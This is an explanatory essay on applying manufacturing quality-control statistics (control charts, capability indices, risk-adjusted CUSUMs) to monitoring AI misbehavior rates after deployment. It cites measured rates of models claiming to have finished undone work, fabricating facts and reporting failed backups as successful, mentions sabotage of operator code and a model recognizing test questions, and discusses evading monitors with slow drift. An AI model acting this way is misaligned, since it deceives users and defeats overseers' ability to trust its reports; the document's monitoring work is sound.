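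One remedy is to divide the tolerated error among the charts, a method called the Bonferroni correction. Williams and colleagues did this when they searched production traffic for new kinds of misbehavior. They allowed a 5% chance of missing any sufficiently common kind, assumed there were at most ten, and gave each one 0.5%. To hold 20 control charts to a combined false-alarm rate of 0.27% a week, a laboratory would have to widen the limits from 3σ to about 3.8σ. The chance of catching the rise in hateful content in its first week would then fall from 92% to 81%. For violent content, the average wait for an alarm on the p-chart would grow from 42 weeks to about 260.

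AI laboratories have a better option, because they can nearly always draw more data from the same week. When the hateful-content chart raises an alarm, the laboratory can grade another 100,000 turns from that week and check whether the new count also exceeds 30. If the rate has not changed, the new count will exceed this limit only about once in 350 times. If the rate has risen to 39.0, both counts will exceed the limit 84% of the time. This method detects the increase slightly more often than the wider limits do, with far fewer false alarms, and the laboratory does the extra grading only after an alarm.

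Confirming a small rise requires a larger second sample. Two million turns would contain about 228 cases of violent content at the old rate and 274 at the new one. A cutoff halfway between those counts would identify the correct rate more than nine times in ten.

Different alarms call for different responses. According to Pazhayattil, in *Continued Process Verification*, a drug industry working group calls points outside the control limits "yellow flags". It separates them from specification failures, which go straight to a formal quality investigation, and its response depends on what the company was measuring and how strong the signal is. For an AI laboratory, a yellow flag on requests for weapons advice should get attention the same day, while one on how often the model needlessly asks for confirmation could wait for next week's data point.

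### Weeks that differ by more than chance

OpenAI's data suggest that the true rate varies even when nothing has gone wrong, whereas every calculation so far has assumed that it stays constant. Williams and colleagues found that violation rates often varied more within one deployment than between one model and the next. This held for the median category, but above the 75th percentile the variation between models was larger, so the very largest changes tended to come with a new model.

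The comparison has several weaknesses. The researchers left out GPT-5.4 because its data covered too little of its time in use. OpenAI updated system prompts and made other adjustments during these deployments, so some of the variation within a deployment came from changes to the serving system. Sampling error probably also contributed to that variation. The roughly 200,000 conversations for GPT-5 cover 14 weeks, or about 14,000 a week, so a violation with a rate of 10 per 100,000 would appear once or twice in a typical week and not at all in about a quarter of weeks, even if the true rate stayed constant.

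Still, the true rate probably changes from week to week, because users' requests vary so much. If it does, larger samples make textbook limits worse. The formula divides by n, so the limits narrow around the average as the laboratory grades more turns, but the real differences between weeks don't shrink. Eventually, nearly every ordinary fluctuation falls outside the limits and triggers an alarm.

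For example, *Prime Charts for Count Data with Very Large Subgroups* reproduces 20 weeks of data on the share of emergency patients whom British hospitals saw within four hours. There were about 280,000 visits a week, and the average share was 95.3%. The p-chart's binomial formula gives limits of about 95.2% and 95.4%, and 16 of the 20 weeks fall outside them. A week can fall outside these limits without anything unusual happening, because the formula leaves out staffing, weather and everything else that makes one week different from another.

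The statistician David Laney proposed a correction in 2002. It uses the baseline to estimate how much more the points vary than the formula predicts:

1. For each week, divide the difference between its rate and the average rate by the formula's σ. The result, z, is the number of standard deviations from the average.
2. Take the absolute difference between each week's z and the previous week's.
3. Average these differences and divide by 1.128, the average difference between two random draws from a standard bell curve.
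4. Multiply the width of the limits by the result.

If random sampling explains all the variation, the factor is about 1 and the limits hardly change. For the hospital data, the factor is 10.6, which widens the limits to about 94.0% and 96.6%. All 20 weeks fall inside them.

The next table shows what could happen at an AI laboratory if the true rate of hateful content averaged 17.8 per 100,000 and fluctuated from week to week with a standard deviation of 3.6, or 20% of the average. The 20% is illustrative, because OpenAI's comparison does not separate real fluctuation from sampling error.

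| Turns graded per week | Textbook upper limit | Ordinary weeks outside the textbook limits | Upper limit with Laney's correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 30.5 | 2% | 34.4 |
| 1 million | 21.8 | 29% | 29.2 |
| 10 million | 19.1 | 72% | 28.6 |

At 100,000 turns the problem is easy to miss because sampling error is still the larger source of variation, but false alarms come about every 46 weeks, several times as often as the formula predicts. At 10 million turns, almost three-quarters of ordinary weeks raise an alarm. Problems can start at much smaller sample sizes when the event is common. Minitab's *overdispersion and underdispersion* shows a p-chart with misleadingly narrow limits at about 2,500 observations per point.

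In the last column, grading 100 times as many turns lowers the corrected limit only from 34.4 to 28.6. Beyond about a million turns a week, more grading hardly improves this chart, and the laboratory would learn more by finding out why its weeks differ. Similarly, the confirmation sample described above can show that the rate really was higher that week, but not that the week was abnormal.

Wider limits also make the chart less sensitive. If the new rate also fluctuated by 20%, the laboratory, with 100,000 turns and the corrected limit, would catch the jump to 39.0 in its first week about two times in three. The 20% rise in violent content would be no larger than a typical week's fluctuation. A CUSUM could still detect it, but the laboratory would have to raise h to allow for the extra variation, and detection would take longer than 15 weeks.

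Applying Laney's correction automatically carries a more serious risk, because the correction treats all the week-to-week variation in the baseline as normal. Suppose the laboratory edited its system prompt every other week during the baseline, and each edit moved the violation rate. Someone could trace those movements to the edits, but the correction would widen the limits to cover them, and later edits with effects of the same size would go unnoticed. The laboratory should therefore calculate the factor from weeks when the configuration did not change, or at least leave out the differences between weeks on either side of a change. OpenAI's published comparison could not exclude configuration changes in this way, so it is weak evidence about how much a fixed model's rates vary.

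Donald Wheeler, a prominent writer on control charts, has suggested setting limits from the differences between successive points, as for ordinary measurements, instead of using the binomial formula. Laney notes that his own chart gives the same limits as Wheeler's when every week has the same sample size. Zwetsloot and colleagues think Wheeler's approach works well if the variation between points reflects only common causes and sampling error. A laboratory that keeps changing its product will find that condition hard to meet.

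### Is a control chart a hypothesis test?

Statisticians have argued for decades about what a point outside the limits means. In a 2000 review, Woodall described the field's disputes as "frequent and often very intense", and one was about how control charts relate to hypothesis tests.

On one view, a control chart is a series of hypothesis tests. The null hypothesis is that the points are independent draws from one unchanging bell curve, and a point outside the limits rejects it at a significance level of 0.27%. Wheeler and others deny that the chart is a hypothesis test. Michel Baudin replies on his blog (2024) that the procedure has the features of one.

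Wheeler's side can point out that Shewhart justified the limits in 1931 with Chebyshev's inequality, under which no more than about 11% of the points from a stable process fall outside 3σ, whatever their distribution. The 0.27% figure came later and assumes a normal distribution. For 20 charts, 0.27% means a false alarm about every 19 weeks, while 11% would mean about two every week. Any average run length in weeks, including those above, depends on a model of how the data behave.

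The critics are also right that nobody can compare two charts without such a model. The claim that a CUSUM finds the rise in violent content in 15 weeks instead of 42 is a statement about probabilities, and a laboratory that refused to calculate them would have no basis for choosing h. Zwetsloot and colleagues, who include Woodall, take a middle position. They consider the bell curve inappropriate when a company first examines its baseline, because the company does not yet know whether the process is stable. Once the baseline is stable, they accept the bell curve as a sometimes useful approximation for working out how a chart will perform.

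For an AI laboratory this seems about right, except that it may never get a baseline as stable as a good tablet press provides. It can use calculated run lengths to choose between designs, but should not expect them to predict how often its charts will raise an alarm. It can measure the alarm rate directly by running the finished rules on data from past weeks in which, as far as anyone knows, nothing changed. If the calculation predicts one alarm in those weeks and the charts produce nine, either the statistical model used to set the limits is wrong or something changed and nobody recorded it.

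## Capability indices: how much margin a model has

A stable misbehavior rate can still be too high, so a laboratory also has to compare it with a specification limit. Manufacturers usually summarize this comparison with a capability index, which divides the distance to the limit by the process's variation.

### Cp, Cpk and Ppk

Let USL and LSL be the upper and lower specification limits, μ the process average and σ its standard deviation. NIST's *What is Process Capability?* gives the two most common indices as

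Cp = (USL − LSL) / 6σ

Cpk = the smaller of (USL − μ) / 3σ and (μ − LSL) / 3σ

The earlier tablet press has a target of 500 mg and a normal range of 494 to 506 mg. If that range covers three standard deviations on each side, σ is 2 mg. If the specification allows 490 to 510 mg, Cp is 20/12, or 1.67, and Cpk is the same as long as the average stays at 500 mg. A worn feeder that lowers the average to 496 mg does not change Cp, because Cp ignores the average, but Cpk falls to 6/6, or 1.00, and about 1,350 tablets per million are too light.

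Ppk uses the same formula as Cpk but a different standard deviation. For Cpk, a company estimates σ from the differences between neighboring results, which leaves out slow movements of the average. For Ppk, it uses the standard deviation of all the results together. Suppose the average shifts with each shipment of powder, and these shifts have a standard deviation of 1.5 mg. The variances add, so the overall standard deviation is 2.5 mg, and Ppk is 10/7.5, or 1.33.

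Steiner, Abraham and MacKay, in *Understanding Process Capability Indices*, give a machining example in which 100 measurements of a shaft had a Cpk of 1.71 but a Ppk of only 1.32. They prefer Ppk because customers receive all the variation, whatever its source. Scherder, Crichton and colleagues (2023), in *Benefits and Challenges of Process Capability Metrics*, also generally favor Ppk for drugs, because changes in raw materials and production campaigns are a normal part of drug manufacturing.

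An index is a poor guide to future output unless the process is stable. Wheeler (2017) argues in *More Capability Confusion* that a process has no well-defined average, standard deviation or capability until someone operates it predictably. Steiner and colleagues describe a cutting tool that wears down until the operator replaces it. A company that measures only the first few parts after each replacement will get a steady chart and a high index, even though the last parts before each replacement are out of specification. An AI laboratory could make the same mistake by measuring a model only in the quiet first week after release.

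### What 1.33 is for

Drug makers use the indices largely to decide which products need attention. Scherder and colleagues propose treating a Ppk of at least 1.33 as low risk, which may justify less monitoring. A Ppk between 1.0 and 1.33 is medium risk, and an expert may need to look at the data. A Ppk below 1.0 is high risk, and the company may need to investigate in detail. Car makers have gone further and written 1.33 into their requirements for suppliers.

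A company never knows the true index, only an estimate, and with few batches the estimate is poor. NIST gives this approximation for the confidence limits:

Cpk ± z√(1/(9n) + Cpk²/(2(n − 1)))

For 30 batches and an estimated index of 1.33, the standard error is 0.185. A one-sided 95% bound uses z = 1.645, so the lower bound is 1.33 − 1.645 × 0.185, or about 1.03. The batches are therefore consistent with a process that only just fits inside its limits.

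Jiang and Yang (2026), in *Finite-Sample Decision Instability in Threshold-Based Process Capability Approval*, studied what happens when companies ignore this uncertainty and compare the estimate with 1.33. A process whose true Cpk is exactly 1.33 passes about half the time, however much data the company collects. By their formula, a process with a true Cpk of 1.20 would pass about one time in five with 30 batches, although it produces five times as many failures as one at 1.33. Processes close to a threshold were common in their dataset of 880 manufactured dimensions.

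In *Case Study*, a set of slides on the FDA's website, the statistician Torbeck recommends comparing the lower bound with the requirement instead. With 30 batches, the estimate would then have to be about 1.7 to meet a requirement of 1.33.

### From an index to a failure rate

If the measurements follow a bell curve, the share beyond one specification limit depends only on the index C for that limit:

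failure rate = Φ(−3C)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. An index of 1.00 means 1,350 failures per million, and 1.33 means about 32. The lower bound of 1.03 means about 1,000, so the 30 batches leave the failure rate uncertain by a factor of about 30.

Misbehavior has only an upper limit, because no rate of misbehavior is too low to accept. Cp has no meaning when there is only one limit, as Jiang and Yang (2026) point out in *Practical Process Capability Indices Workflows*, so it can't be used here. But anyone can work backward through the formula for one limit to convert a published misbehavior rate into an index. The table does this for three of the rates that Williams and colleagues measured in ChatGPT traffic.

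| Violation | Model | Rate per 100,000 turns | Equivalent index | Drug makers' risk class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | GPT-5.4 | 322 | 0.91 | High |
| Hateful content | GPT-5.4 | 39 | 1.12 | Medium |
| Extremism | GPT-5.2 | 0.8 | 1.44 | Low |

The fourth column adds no information to the third, because the index is the rate on another scale. That scale makes large changes look small. The almost sixfold rise in extremist content with GPT-5.4 lowers the equivalent index only from 1.44 to 1.30. The risk classes are also misleading here, because they reflect only how often a failure happens, even though helping an extremist group recruit is worse than inventing a date.

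For tablets, the index adds information because it takes into account how far the weights are from the limits. If 30 tablets all weigh within the limits, the count of failures alone shows only that the failure rate is probably below 10%. If their weights also follow a bell curve and give a Cpk of 1.33, the same 30 tablets show that the rate is probably below about 0.1%. A pass/fail label on a model's response doesn't record how close the response was to the limit.

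A laboratory might try to recover the distance to the limit by calculating a capability index from weekly rates. Suppose the limit for hateful content is 50 per 100,000 turns and the true rate is a steady 39. If the laboratory grades 100,000 turns a week, the weekly rate varies by chance with a standard deviation of 6.2, and the index is 0.59. If it grades a million, the standard deviation falls to 2.0 and the index rises to 1.86, even though the model has not improved.

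### Why a bell curve fails for behavior scores

The grader could also score each response from 0 to 100, and we could treat the scores like weights. Suppose it scores responses for deception, and anything above 50 is a violation. Ordinary responses average 10 with a standard deviation of 8. But in 20 of every 100,000 turns, a tool fails and the model invents the result, and those responses score about 80.

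These failures are so few that they barely change the average and raise the standard deviation only to 8.06. The index is 1.65. A bell curve with that index predicts about one violation in 3 million turns, but there would actually be about 600 in the same number of turns. The invented results come from a separate situation, so the spread of ordinary scores can't be used to estimate how often they occur.

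Manufacturers have similar trouble with single measurements that don't follow a bell curve. In a Quality Digest example, a process that should produce one defect per billion at each limit actually produces 580 per million. Steiner and colleagues describe two processes with the same average, standard deviation and index but different failure rates, because one distribution is skewed.

A common index for such data replaces the three standard deviations with the distance from the median to the 99.865th percentile, which 135 of every 100,000 results exceed. This helps with a skewed distribution, but it would not help in the deception example. Only 20 turns in 100,000 are violations, so the percentile falls among the ordinary responses, at a score of about 34, and the index is still about 1.6. A laboratory that has collected enough turns to see the violations can count them instead of relying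 on an index.

Scores may still help find near misses. If ordinary responses start scoring 30 instead of 10, someone should read them, even if the laboratory can't convert the change into a failure rate.

### The argument over capability indices

Some statisticians would abolish the indices in manufacturing too. Pyzdek Institute's *It's Time to Ditch Process Capability Indices* cites a conference paper by Pignatiello and Ramberg with the subtitle "Just say no!" and adds its own objections. People calculate indices for unstable processes and for data that don't follow a bell curve. A supplier can raise its index by choosing a study period too short to include the usual disturbances. A low index doesn't show whether to reduce the variation or move the average. Even when the assumptions hold, an estimated yield (the share of output that passes) gives the same information in a form more people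 understand.

W. Edwards Deming, who did much to spread statistical quality control, had a different objection. A reader's comment on Hindle (2019), *Process Capability*, quotes him as writing that Cpk "has no meaning in terms of loss" and that a company can raise it as far as it likes by widening the specification. In an example from Scherder and colleagues, widening the specification from 95–105 to 90–110 raises the Ppk of the same 30 batches from 0.88 to 1.97.

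Even some specialists have been lukewarm about capability indices. Pearn, Kotz and Johnson (1992) offered help to anyone "(unfortunately) required to use them" and saw the indices mainly as indicators of the expected share of failures.

The defenders accept many of these complaints but think better reporting can address them. Steiner and colleagues want every Ppk to come with a control chart, a histogram and at least 100 observations. Scherder and colleagues think an inaccurate failure rate may be tolerable if a company uses the index only to decide where to look first. An index also has no units, so a manager can use it to compare tablet weight with moisture content. One reader pointed out in reply to the Pyzdek Institute that the yield of an unstable process is no better a guide to the future than an index.

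For tablets, defenders of capability indices seem to have the better argument. Measured values contain information that a count of failures lacks, and a company that makes 30 batches a year needs it. But the argument doesn't extend to pass/fail labels on millions of turns. An AI laboratory can already compare violations by their rate.

### Who sets the limit for deception or sabotage

Deming's complaint about widening the specification also applies to rates, since any rate is acceptable if the limit is high enough. Drug companies propose their specifications and regulators approve them, but the limits often come from the process itself. Scherder and colleagues explain that companies often cannot translate what a patient needs into a numerical range, particularly for biological drugs. Companies instead set the limits three standard deviations either side of the average of their early batches.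 The resulting index is at most about 1, regardless of how good the drug is for patients.

Williams and colleagues report rates for 20 kinds of violation but no acceptable rate for any of them. Setting limits from those rates would make the model's existing faults the standard, so someone has to judge how much harm is acceptable. The operator is well placed to set the limit for violations of its own restrictions, since these mostly harm the operator. Deception and sabotage can hurt people who have no contract with the laboratory, so a laboratory that profits from releasing the model should not decide alone how much of either is tolerable. It should also publish the limit before it knows the new model's rate.

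A limit of zero for deception would have ruled out GPT-5.4. It claimed to have finished work it had not done in 259 of every 100,000 turns, and presented uncertain information as certain in 247. Some of these cases are probably trivial and others serious, so a single limit for deception would make little sense.

Zero is a more natural limit for sabotage. A model that deliberately damages its operator's code may have a reason to do it again, whereas one slightly overweight tablet is little evidence about the next. But no sample can show that a rate is zero, and a laboratory that fails its own specification at the first confirmed case has an incentive not to look hard. Makers of sterile drugs have a workable compromise. They want no contaminated units, but they design the sterilizing step so that the chance of a microbe surviving in any one unit is at most one in a million.

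A laboratory could similarly set a very low but nonzero limit on sabotage as the standard it has to demonstrate. It could still treat every confirmed case as an emergency, including cases that fall within the limit.

### Severity and volume

The usual standard for a capable process is a failure rate of 32 per million. In a batch of 2 million tablets, that is 64 tablets, most of them only just outside the limit and probably harmless. For a model that gives a million responses a day, it is 32 failures a day, and at 100 million responses it is 3,200. Even 32 a day would be a disaster if each failure deleted a database.

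The FDA asks manufacturers to control variation in proportion to the risk it creates, and Scherder and colleagues suggest acting earlier for products with high volume or critical medical importance. The limits below are again calculated from a tolerable number of failures, this time for each severity class. The numbers are illustrative and assume a million responses a day.

| Severity | Example | Tolerable number | Limit per million responses |
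|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Asks for needless confirmation | 1,000 a day | 1,000 |
| Moderate | Claims to have checked a source that it did not open | 100 a day | 100 |
| Serious | Reports a failed backup as successful | 1 a day | 1 |
| Critical | Sabotages its operator's code | 1 in ten years | 0.0003 |

The standard of 32 per million would be needlessly strict for the first two classes and much too lax for the others.

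If traffic grew a hundredfold, keeping the same tolerable number of failures would make every permitted failure rate a hundred times lower. Keeping the rate fixed instead seems reasonable for harms that fall on the user, such as a needless question, because each user's risk stays the same and many more people benefit. A fixed rate is harder to justify for harms to other people. Someone whose records an agent leaks gains nothing from the agent's popularity, and society has to cope with the total number of leaks. The laboratory should therefore limit both the number and the rate of serious and critical failures.

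### What to report instead

For each severity class, a laboratory should report the measured failure rate, an upper confidence bound on that rate, the limit, and the number of failures a day that the bound implies. This is already an accepted way to describe pass/fail processes. ASTM's capability standard (2015) covers pass/fail data as well as the usual indices, and refers to a separate standard on upper confidence bounds for failure rates.

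GPT-5.4's rate of hateful content was 39 per 100,000 in a sample of about 700,000 conversations. If the grader was accurate, the one-sided 95% upper bound is about 43 per 100,000. At a million responses a day, that is up to 430 hateful responses. Rates and counts like these are much easier to argue about than a capability index of 1.12, which is equivalent to the observed rate.

The upper bound matters most when violations are few. GPT-5.2's rate of 0.8 per 100,000 for extremist content comes from about two cases in roughly 200,000 conversations. The upper bound is about 3.1, nearly four times the estimate.

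A laboratory should count a limit as met only if the upper bound on the model's rate is below it. A model whose true rate is exactly at the limit would then pass at most about 5% of the time, instead of about half the time under a rule that used only the estimate. However, a good model can fail if the laboratory grades too few turns. With a limit of 50 per 100,000, a model with a true rate of 39 would fail about half the time on a sample of 100,000 turns, but would almost always pass on 700,000. This gives the laboratory a reason to grade more turns, whereas using only the estimate would sometimes pass a model because of a small, lucky sample.

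The laboratory cannot use the rule to show that the model meets the limit for critical failures. Even if it graded all million daily responses, it would need about 30 years with no sabotage to show with 95% confidence that the rate was below one case in ten years. It should publish the bound its data support and state that it has not shown that the model meets the limit.

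## Telling a change in the model from a change around it

A misbehavior rate can rise past its limits without any change in the model. The laboratory needs to know the cause before it chooses a remedy, since reversing last week's update won't help if the rate rose because the users changed.

Drug makers can rule out many such causes by testing incoming ingredients and rejecting any that fail their specifications. An AI system with a narrow job can have an input specification too. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes software at the Mayo Clinic that outlines arteries on CT scans. The software often failed on images from a new type of scanner, so staff stopped sending it images larger than 512 × 512 pixels or slices thinner than 0.5 mm.

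Nobody can write a comparable specification for a general assistant. Requests have no equivalent of particle size to measure, and the same question about a drug overdose may come from a nurse or from someone planning a murder. An assistant that accepted only the kinds of request the laboratory had tested would be much less useful. Some users also look for requests that make the model misbehave, whereas powder suppliers have no reason to try to make the manufacturing process fail.

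A misbehavior rate can therefore move for three reasons:

- The requests change, because new people arrive or existing users ask for different things. This is a form of distribution shift, meaning a change in the inputs or surroundings a model meets, compared with those on which it was tested.
- The model or the serving system changes, for example through new weights or a new system prompt.
- The system and its users affect each other, as when a successful trick for getting round refusals encourages more people to try it.

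*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin et al., 2025) proposes separate statistical tests for a change in the data and for a decline in the model's performance. A single overall rate does not distinguish between the two.

### A rate that doubles while the model stays the same

The imagined assistant from the sampling plan has an overall rate of 20 violations per 100,000 turns. Suppose several companies start using it to handle their email in June. The laboratory sorts turns by what the user asked for and finds the same violation rate in each group as in May.

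| What the user asks for | Violations per 100,000 turns, May and June | Share of turns in May | Share of turns in June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 5 | 80% | 72% |
| A web search or help with a file | 20 | 15% | 16% |
| An action, such as sending email | 200 | 4% | 9% |
| Anything that a fixed filter marks as risky | 500 | 1% | 3% |

The overall rate for June is

0.72 × 5 + 0.16 × 20 + 0.09 × 200 + 0.03 × 500 = 39.8 per 100,000

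The rate has doubled, although the model is no more likely to misbehave on any kind of request. The laboratory can show this in one number by multiplying June's rate for each kind of request by that kind's share of May's requests, then adding the results. The total is 20, the same as May's rate, so the whole increase came from the mix of requests. Epidemiologists make the same adjustment when they compare death rates in countries with younger and older populations.

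Often the model and the mix of requests both change. If the rate for actions had also risen from 200 to 300, the overall rate in June would have been 48.8 and the reweighted rate 24. The model's decline would then account for 4 of the increase if the laboratory used May's shares, but for 9 if it used June's, because a fault in handling actions raises the overall rate more when users request more of them. The laboratory should choose the reference month before it sees the results.

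The reverse case is easier to miss. If risky requests became rarer while the model got worse, the overall rate could stay at 20 and no chart of it would raise an alarm. *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) notes that performance within subgroups can vary while the overall figure stays the same. Checking each subgroup is more sensitive, but it requires more data and many simultaneous tests.

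Reweighting corrects for changes in the relative sizes of the groups, but not for changes within a group. Suppose 10% of the actions requested in one group are file deletions, with 1,100 violations per 100,000, and the rest are routine, with 100 per 100,000. The group's overall rate is 200 per 100,000. If deletions grow to 30% of the group, that rate doubles to 400, and the model appears to have become worse even though it hasn't changed. The reweighted rate also ignores any new kind of request, because its share in May was zero.

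The groups also have to depend on what the user requested, not on what the model did. A new model might send an email when the user only wanted a draft. If the laboratory grouped turns by the action taken, these turns would enlarge the action group, and reweighting would remove the effect of the model's tendency to act unasked.

Even if the adjustment is correct, the laboratory should still compare the unadjusted rate with its specification limit, because users and third parties suffered twice as many violations per turn in June as in May. The laboratory can use the adjusted rate to look for the cause of the increase.

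### Adjusting for risk, as surgeons do

Surgeons have the same difficulty, since a hospital that accepts sicker patients will have more deaths. In *Monitoring surgical performance using risk-adjusted cumulative sum charts*, Steiner, Cook and colleagues (2000) modified the CUSUM, which adds up small deviations over time, to account for how sick patients are. They tried it on 6,994 heart operations at one British center between 1992 and 1998, in which 461 patients died within 30 days.

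They used the first two years to estimate each patient's risk of death from a score based on age, diabetes, kidney function and other factors. The estimates ranged from 2.5% to 86%. If p is a patient's predicted risk, a chart designed to detect a doubling of the odds of death changes by

- ln(2/(1 + p)) if the patient dies
- −ln(1 + p) if the patient survives.

The death of a patient with a 2.5% risk of dying adds 0.67 to the chart's total, while the death of one with a 54% risk adds 0.26. The chart raises an alarm when the total reaches 4.5. With steady performance, false alarms occur about once every 9,600 patients, or nine years at this center. If the odds of death double, the chart raises an alarm after an average of 215 patients.

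Trainee surgeons had a death rate of 2.5%, compared with 6.6% overall. In March 1995, an unadjusted chart signaled that the trainees were doing unusually well. Another unadjusted chart had signaled in late 1994 that an experienced surgeon was doing badly. Both signals disappeared after adjustment for the difficulty of the cases. The trainees had easier cases, and when an operation went seriously wrong, a senior surgeon took over and the case went on the senior surgeon's record. An AI laboratory that passes difficult requests from a small model to a larger one would create the same imbalance between the two models' records.

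The method becomes simpler for rare violations. When p is tiny, each violation adds about 0.69 whatever the request, and each acceptable response subtracts about p. A day's change is therefore roughly

0.69 × (violations found) − (violations expected from that day's requests)

Suppose the laboratory grades 100,000 random turns a day. In June it finds about 40 violations a day, which add 27.6 to a chart's total. An unadjusted chart still subtracts 20, the old expected count, so its total rises by about 7.6 and passes the limit of 4.5 on the first typical day. The adjusted chart subtracts 39.8, the count expected from June's requests, so its total falls back to zero. If the model then became twice as likely to misbehave on every kind of request, the graders would find about 80 violations a day and the adjusted chart's total would rise by about 15 in a day.

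The adjustment is reliable only if the predicted risks are accurate. Steiner and colleagues' scoring system left out some real risk factors, such as the technical difficulty of a patient's arteries, because surgeons judge these and could exaggerate them to make their results look better. An AI laboratory could inflate its predicted risks by accident. If it retrained its risk filter and the new version marked more requests as risky, the expected count would rise and could hide a real decline. The laboratory should keep the filter fixed or run both versions for a while.

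A changing mix can also change how often the chart raises false alarms. In *Modeling the patient mix for risk-adjusted CUSUM charts*, Wittenberg (2022) simulated more than 100,000 scenarios based on the same heart operations. In some of them, a different patient mix almost doubled the expected number of false alarms, even though the chart adjusted for each patient's risk. After a large change in its traffic, a laboratory should recalculate the alarm threshold as well as the expected counts.

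### Fixed questions as a reference standard

Chemists check an instrument for drift by measuring a sample whose composition they know. An AI lab can check a model in a similar way by asking it a fixed set of questions. The lab has to send the questions through the real serving system, with the current system prompt and tools, or it will miss faults in those parts.

The questions also have to be hard enough that the model fails some. If it misbehaves on 50 of 1,000 questions, a later doubling to 100 is very unlikely to be chance. The laboratory can then compare the results with the reweighted rate from production traffic.

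| Reweighted production rate | Rate on fixed questions | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Steady | Steady | If the overall rate moved, the mix of requests changed |
| Up | Up | The model or serving system got worse |
| Up | Steady | Requests changed within a group, or the fault lies outside what the questions cover |
| Steady | Up | The fault affects situations that are rare in real use |

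The third row is the hardest to interpret because a model that recognizes the questions as a test could produce the same pattern. Replaying May's real requests through June's system would help, since real requests look less like a test.

### What hospitals have found

Some hospitals already use control charts on AI systems, but many do not. According to *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, a review of hospital AI, 58.1% of a national sample of US hospitals monitored their AI after installing it in 2024, and most of those had no continuous way to detect drift.

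At the Catharina Hospital in the Netherlands, software outlines organs on scans for radiotherapy planning, and clinicians correct the outlines. *Statistical process control for performance monitoring and continuous quality assurance* (van Acht, van Gruijthuijsen and colleagues, 2025) charts the size of these corrections over six months, covering 3,093 outlines. The hospital upgraded the software after 15 weeks. For the humerus, the upper arm bone, trend rules gave no alarms before the upgrade and four afterwards, and the moving average went outside the control limits. Clinicians noticed the decline in their daily work around the same time. The timing points to the upgrade as the cause, and an AI laboratory that records every configuration change could make the same kind of inference. The trend rules also raised 13 other alarms, but none was followed by a lasting move outside the limits.

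The Mayo Clinic's charts mostly picked up changes around the software. Cook and colleagues monitor 17 algorithms that together run more than 10,000 times a week. One algorithm's weekly count fell to zero because someone had renamed a series of scans and the routing system no longer recognized it. Another chart showed a spike in the number of results radiologists had reviewed, because one new user was clicking on the wrong results. Staff found these causes by tracing the images' route and talking to people, and no statistical adjustment would have found them.

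In a British study, *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* (Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues, 2026), researchers ran stored chest X-rays through two commercial AI products and used risk-adjusted CUSUMs to track how often each product reported each finding. Neither company updated its product during the study, but the charts still signaled changes in four findings. Chance could explain some of these, because each chart had about a 5% risk of a false alarm and the researchers ran many charts. The rest presumably came from differences between patients that the adjustment missed, as it covered only age and sex. The results come from one hospital group and 898 X-rays, and some of the researchers work for the company that makes the monitoring platform. Still, they suggest that a change left unexplained by an adjustment shouldn't automatically be blamed on the model.

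### When the system affects its own results

Luis and colleagues also asked clinicians to accept or reject the products' findings. At one of the two sites, acceptance rose from about 71% in the first session to 83% in the tenth, according to the study's statistical model. The products had not improved, so the clinicians may have learned when to trust them or stopped checking carefully, but the study could not establish which. The Dutch charts have a similar weakness, because clinicians who grow less careful make fewer corrections. An AI laboratory that measured quality by how often programmers accept suggested code could mistake growing trust for a better model.

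A prediction can also change the outcome it predicts. Feng and colleagues give the example of an algorithm that predicts which patients will return to the hospital within 30 days. Suppose it flags 100 patients, of whom 60 would return without extra help, and follow-up appointments prevent half of those returns. Only 30 come back, so the algorithm seems to have been right about 30% of the patients it flagged instead of 60%. A chart of its accuracy would show a sharp decline just when clinicians started to act on its predictions. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* adds that this bias grows the more the model improves patients' outcomes.

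A chat model can affect its own results by changing which requests it gets. If a new model refuses more firmly to help with fraud, fraudsters may leave, and the share of risky requests will fall. Reweighting would attribute this drop to a change in users, even though the new model caused it.

A developer can measure the full effect of an update by keeping a random 5% of users on the old configuration for several weeks. If violations rise equally in both groups, the cause is probably outside the update. If they rise only among users of the new configuration, the update is responsible, either directly or by changing how people use the assistant. At 10 million turns a day, the 5% would still produce 500,000 turns a day to sample from. The comparison misses effects that spread between the groups, such as a trick that someone discovers on the new model and posts on a public forum.

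In medicine, withholding a useful prediction from randomly chosen patients raises ethical objections because they may get worse care. Keeping some users on last month's version of an AI assistant is usually easier to defend, unless the update fixes a dangerous fault.

### Observations that depend on earlier ones

Most formulas for standard control charts assume that observations are independent. Xie (2026) argues in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* that trustworthy deployment of language models is a problem of statistical process control, but that the independence assumption fails there. Users adapt to earlier answers, tools return results that shape later steps, and engineers update the model in response to what they observe.

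Xie therefore treats the whole interaction as the unit of analysis: a prompt, a response and any feedback that follows. Any part may depend on everything that came before. The laboratory reduces each interaction to a score, for example for safety or accuracy. To check whether the scores still behave as they used to, given the recent past, it calculates a statistic from the scores so far and raises an alarm when that statistic passes a threshold. Xie notes that after a confirmed change, earlier guarantees about the system's accuracy may no longer hold, and the laboratory may have to establish them again.

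The article is a short discussion piece and does not test a chart on real traffic, but a simple calculation shows why dependence between weeks matters. Suppose half of each week's deviation from the average carries over to the next week, as might happen while a news story fades. Laney's correction uses the differences between neighboring weeks, which understate how much the rate varies because neighboring weeks resemble each other. If nearly all the variation is of this kind, his limits will be about 2.1 true standard deviations from the average instead of 3, and false alarms will come about every 30 weeks instead of every 370. A laboratory can avoid this by predicting each week's rate from previous weeks and charting the prediction errors, which should be closer to independent.

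Dependence over time also makes it harder to choose a baseline. In *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026) simulated five AI agents that answered 50 questions and learned from one another. The right answers to ten of the questions changed from time to time, as with a question about today's weather. Agents that could replace old answers did much better on these ten than agents that could not. A chart with a fixed baseline kept raising alarms as the agents learned, although nothing was wrong. Recalculating the limits from the latest 200 time steps removed most of these alarms. But a chart with a moving baseline can adjust to a harmful change that happens slowly enough, and so miss it. Helm and colleagues conjecture that every monitor faces this trade-off.

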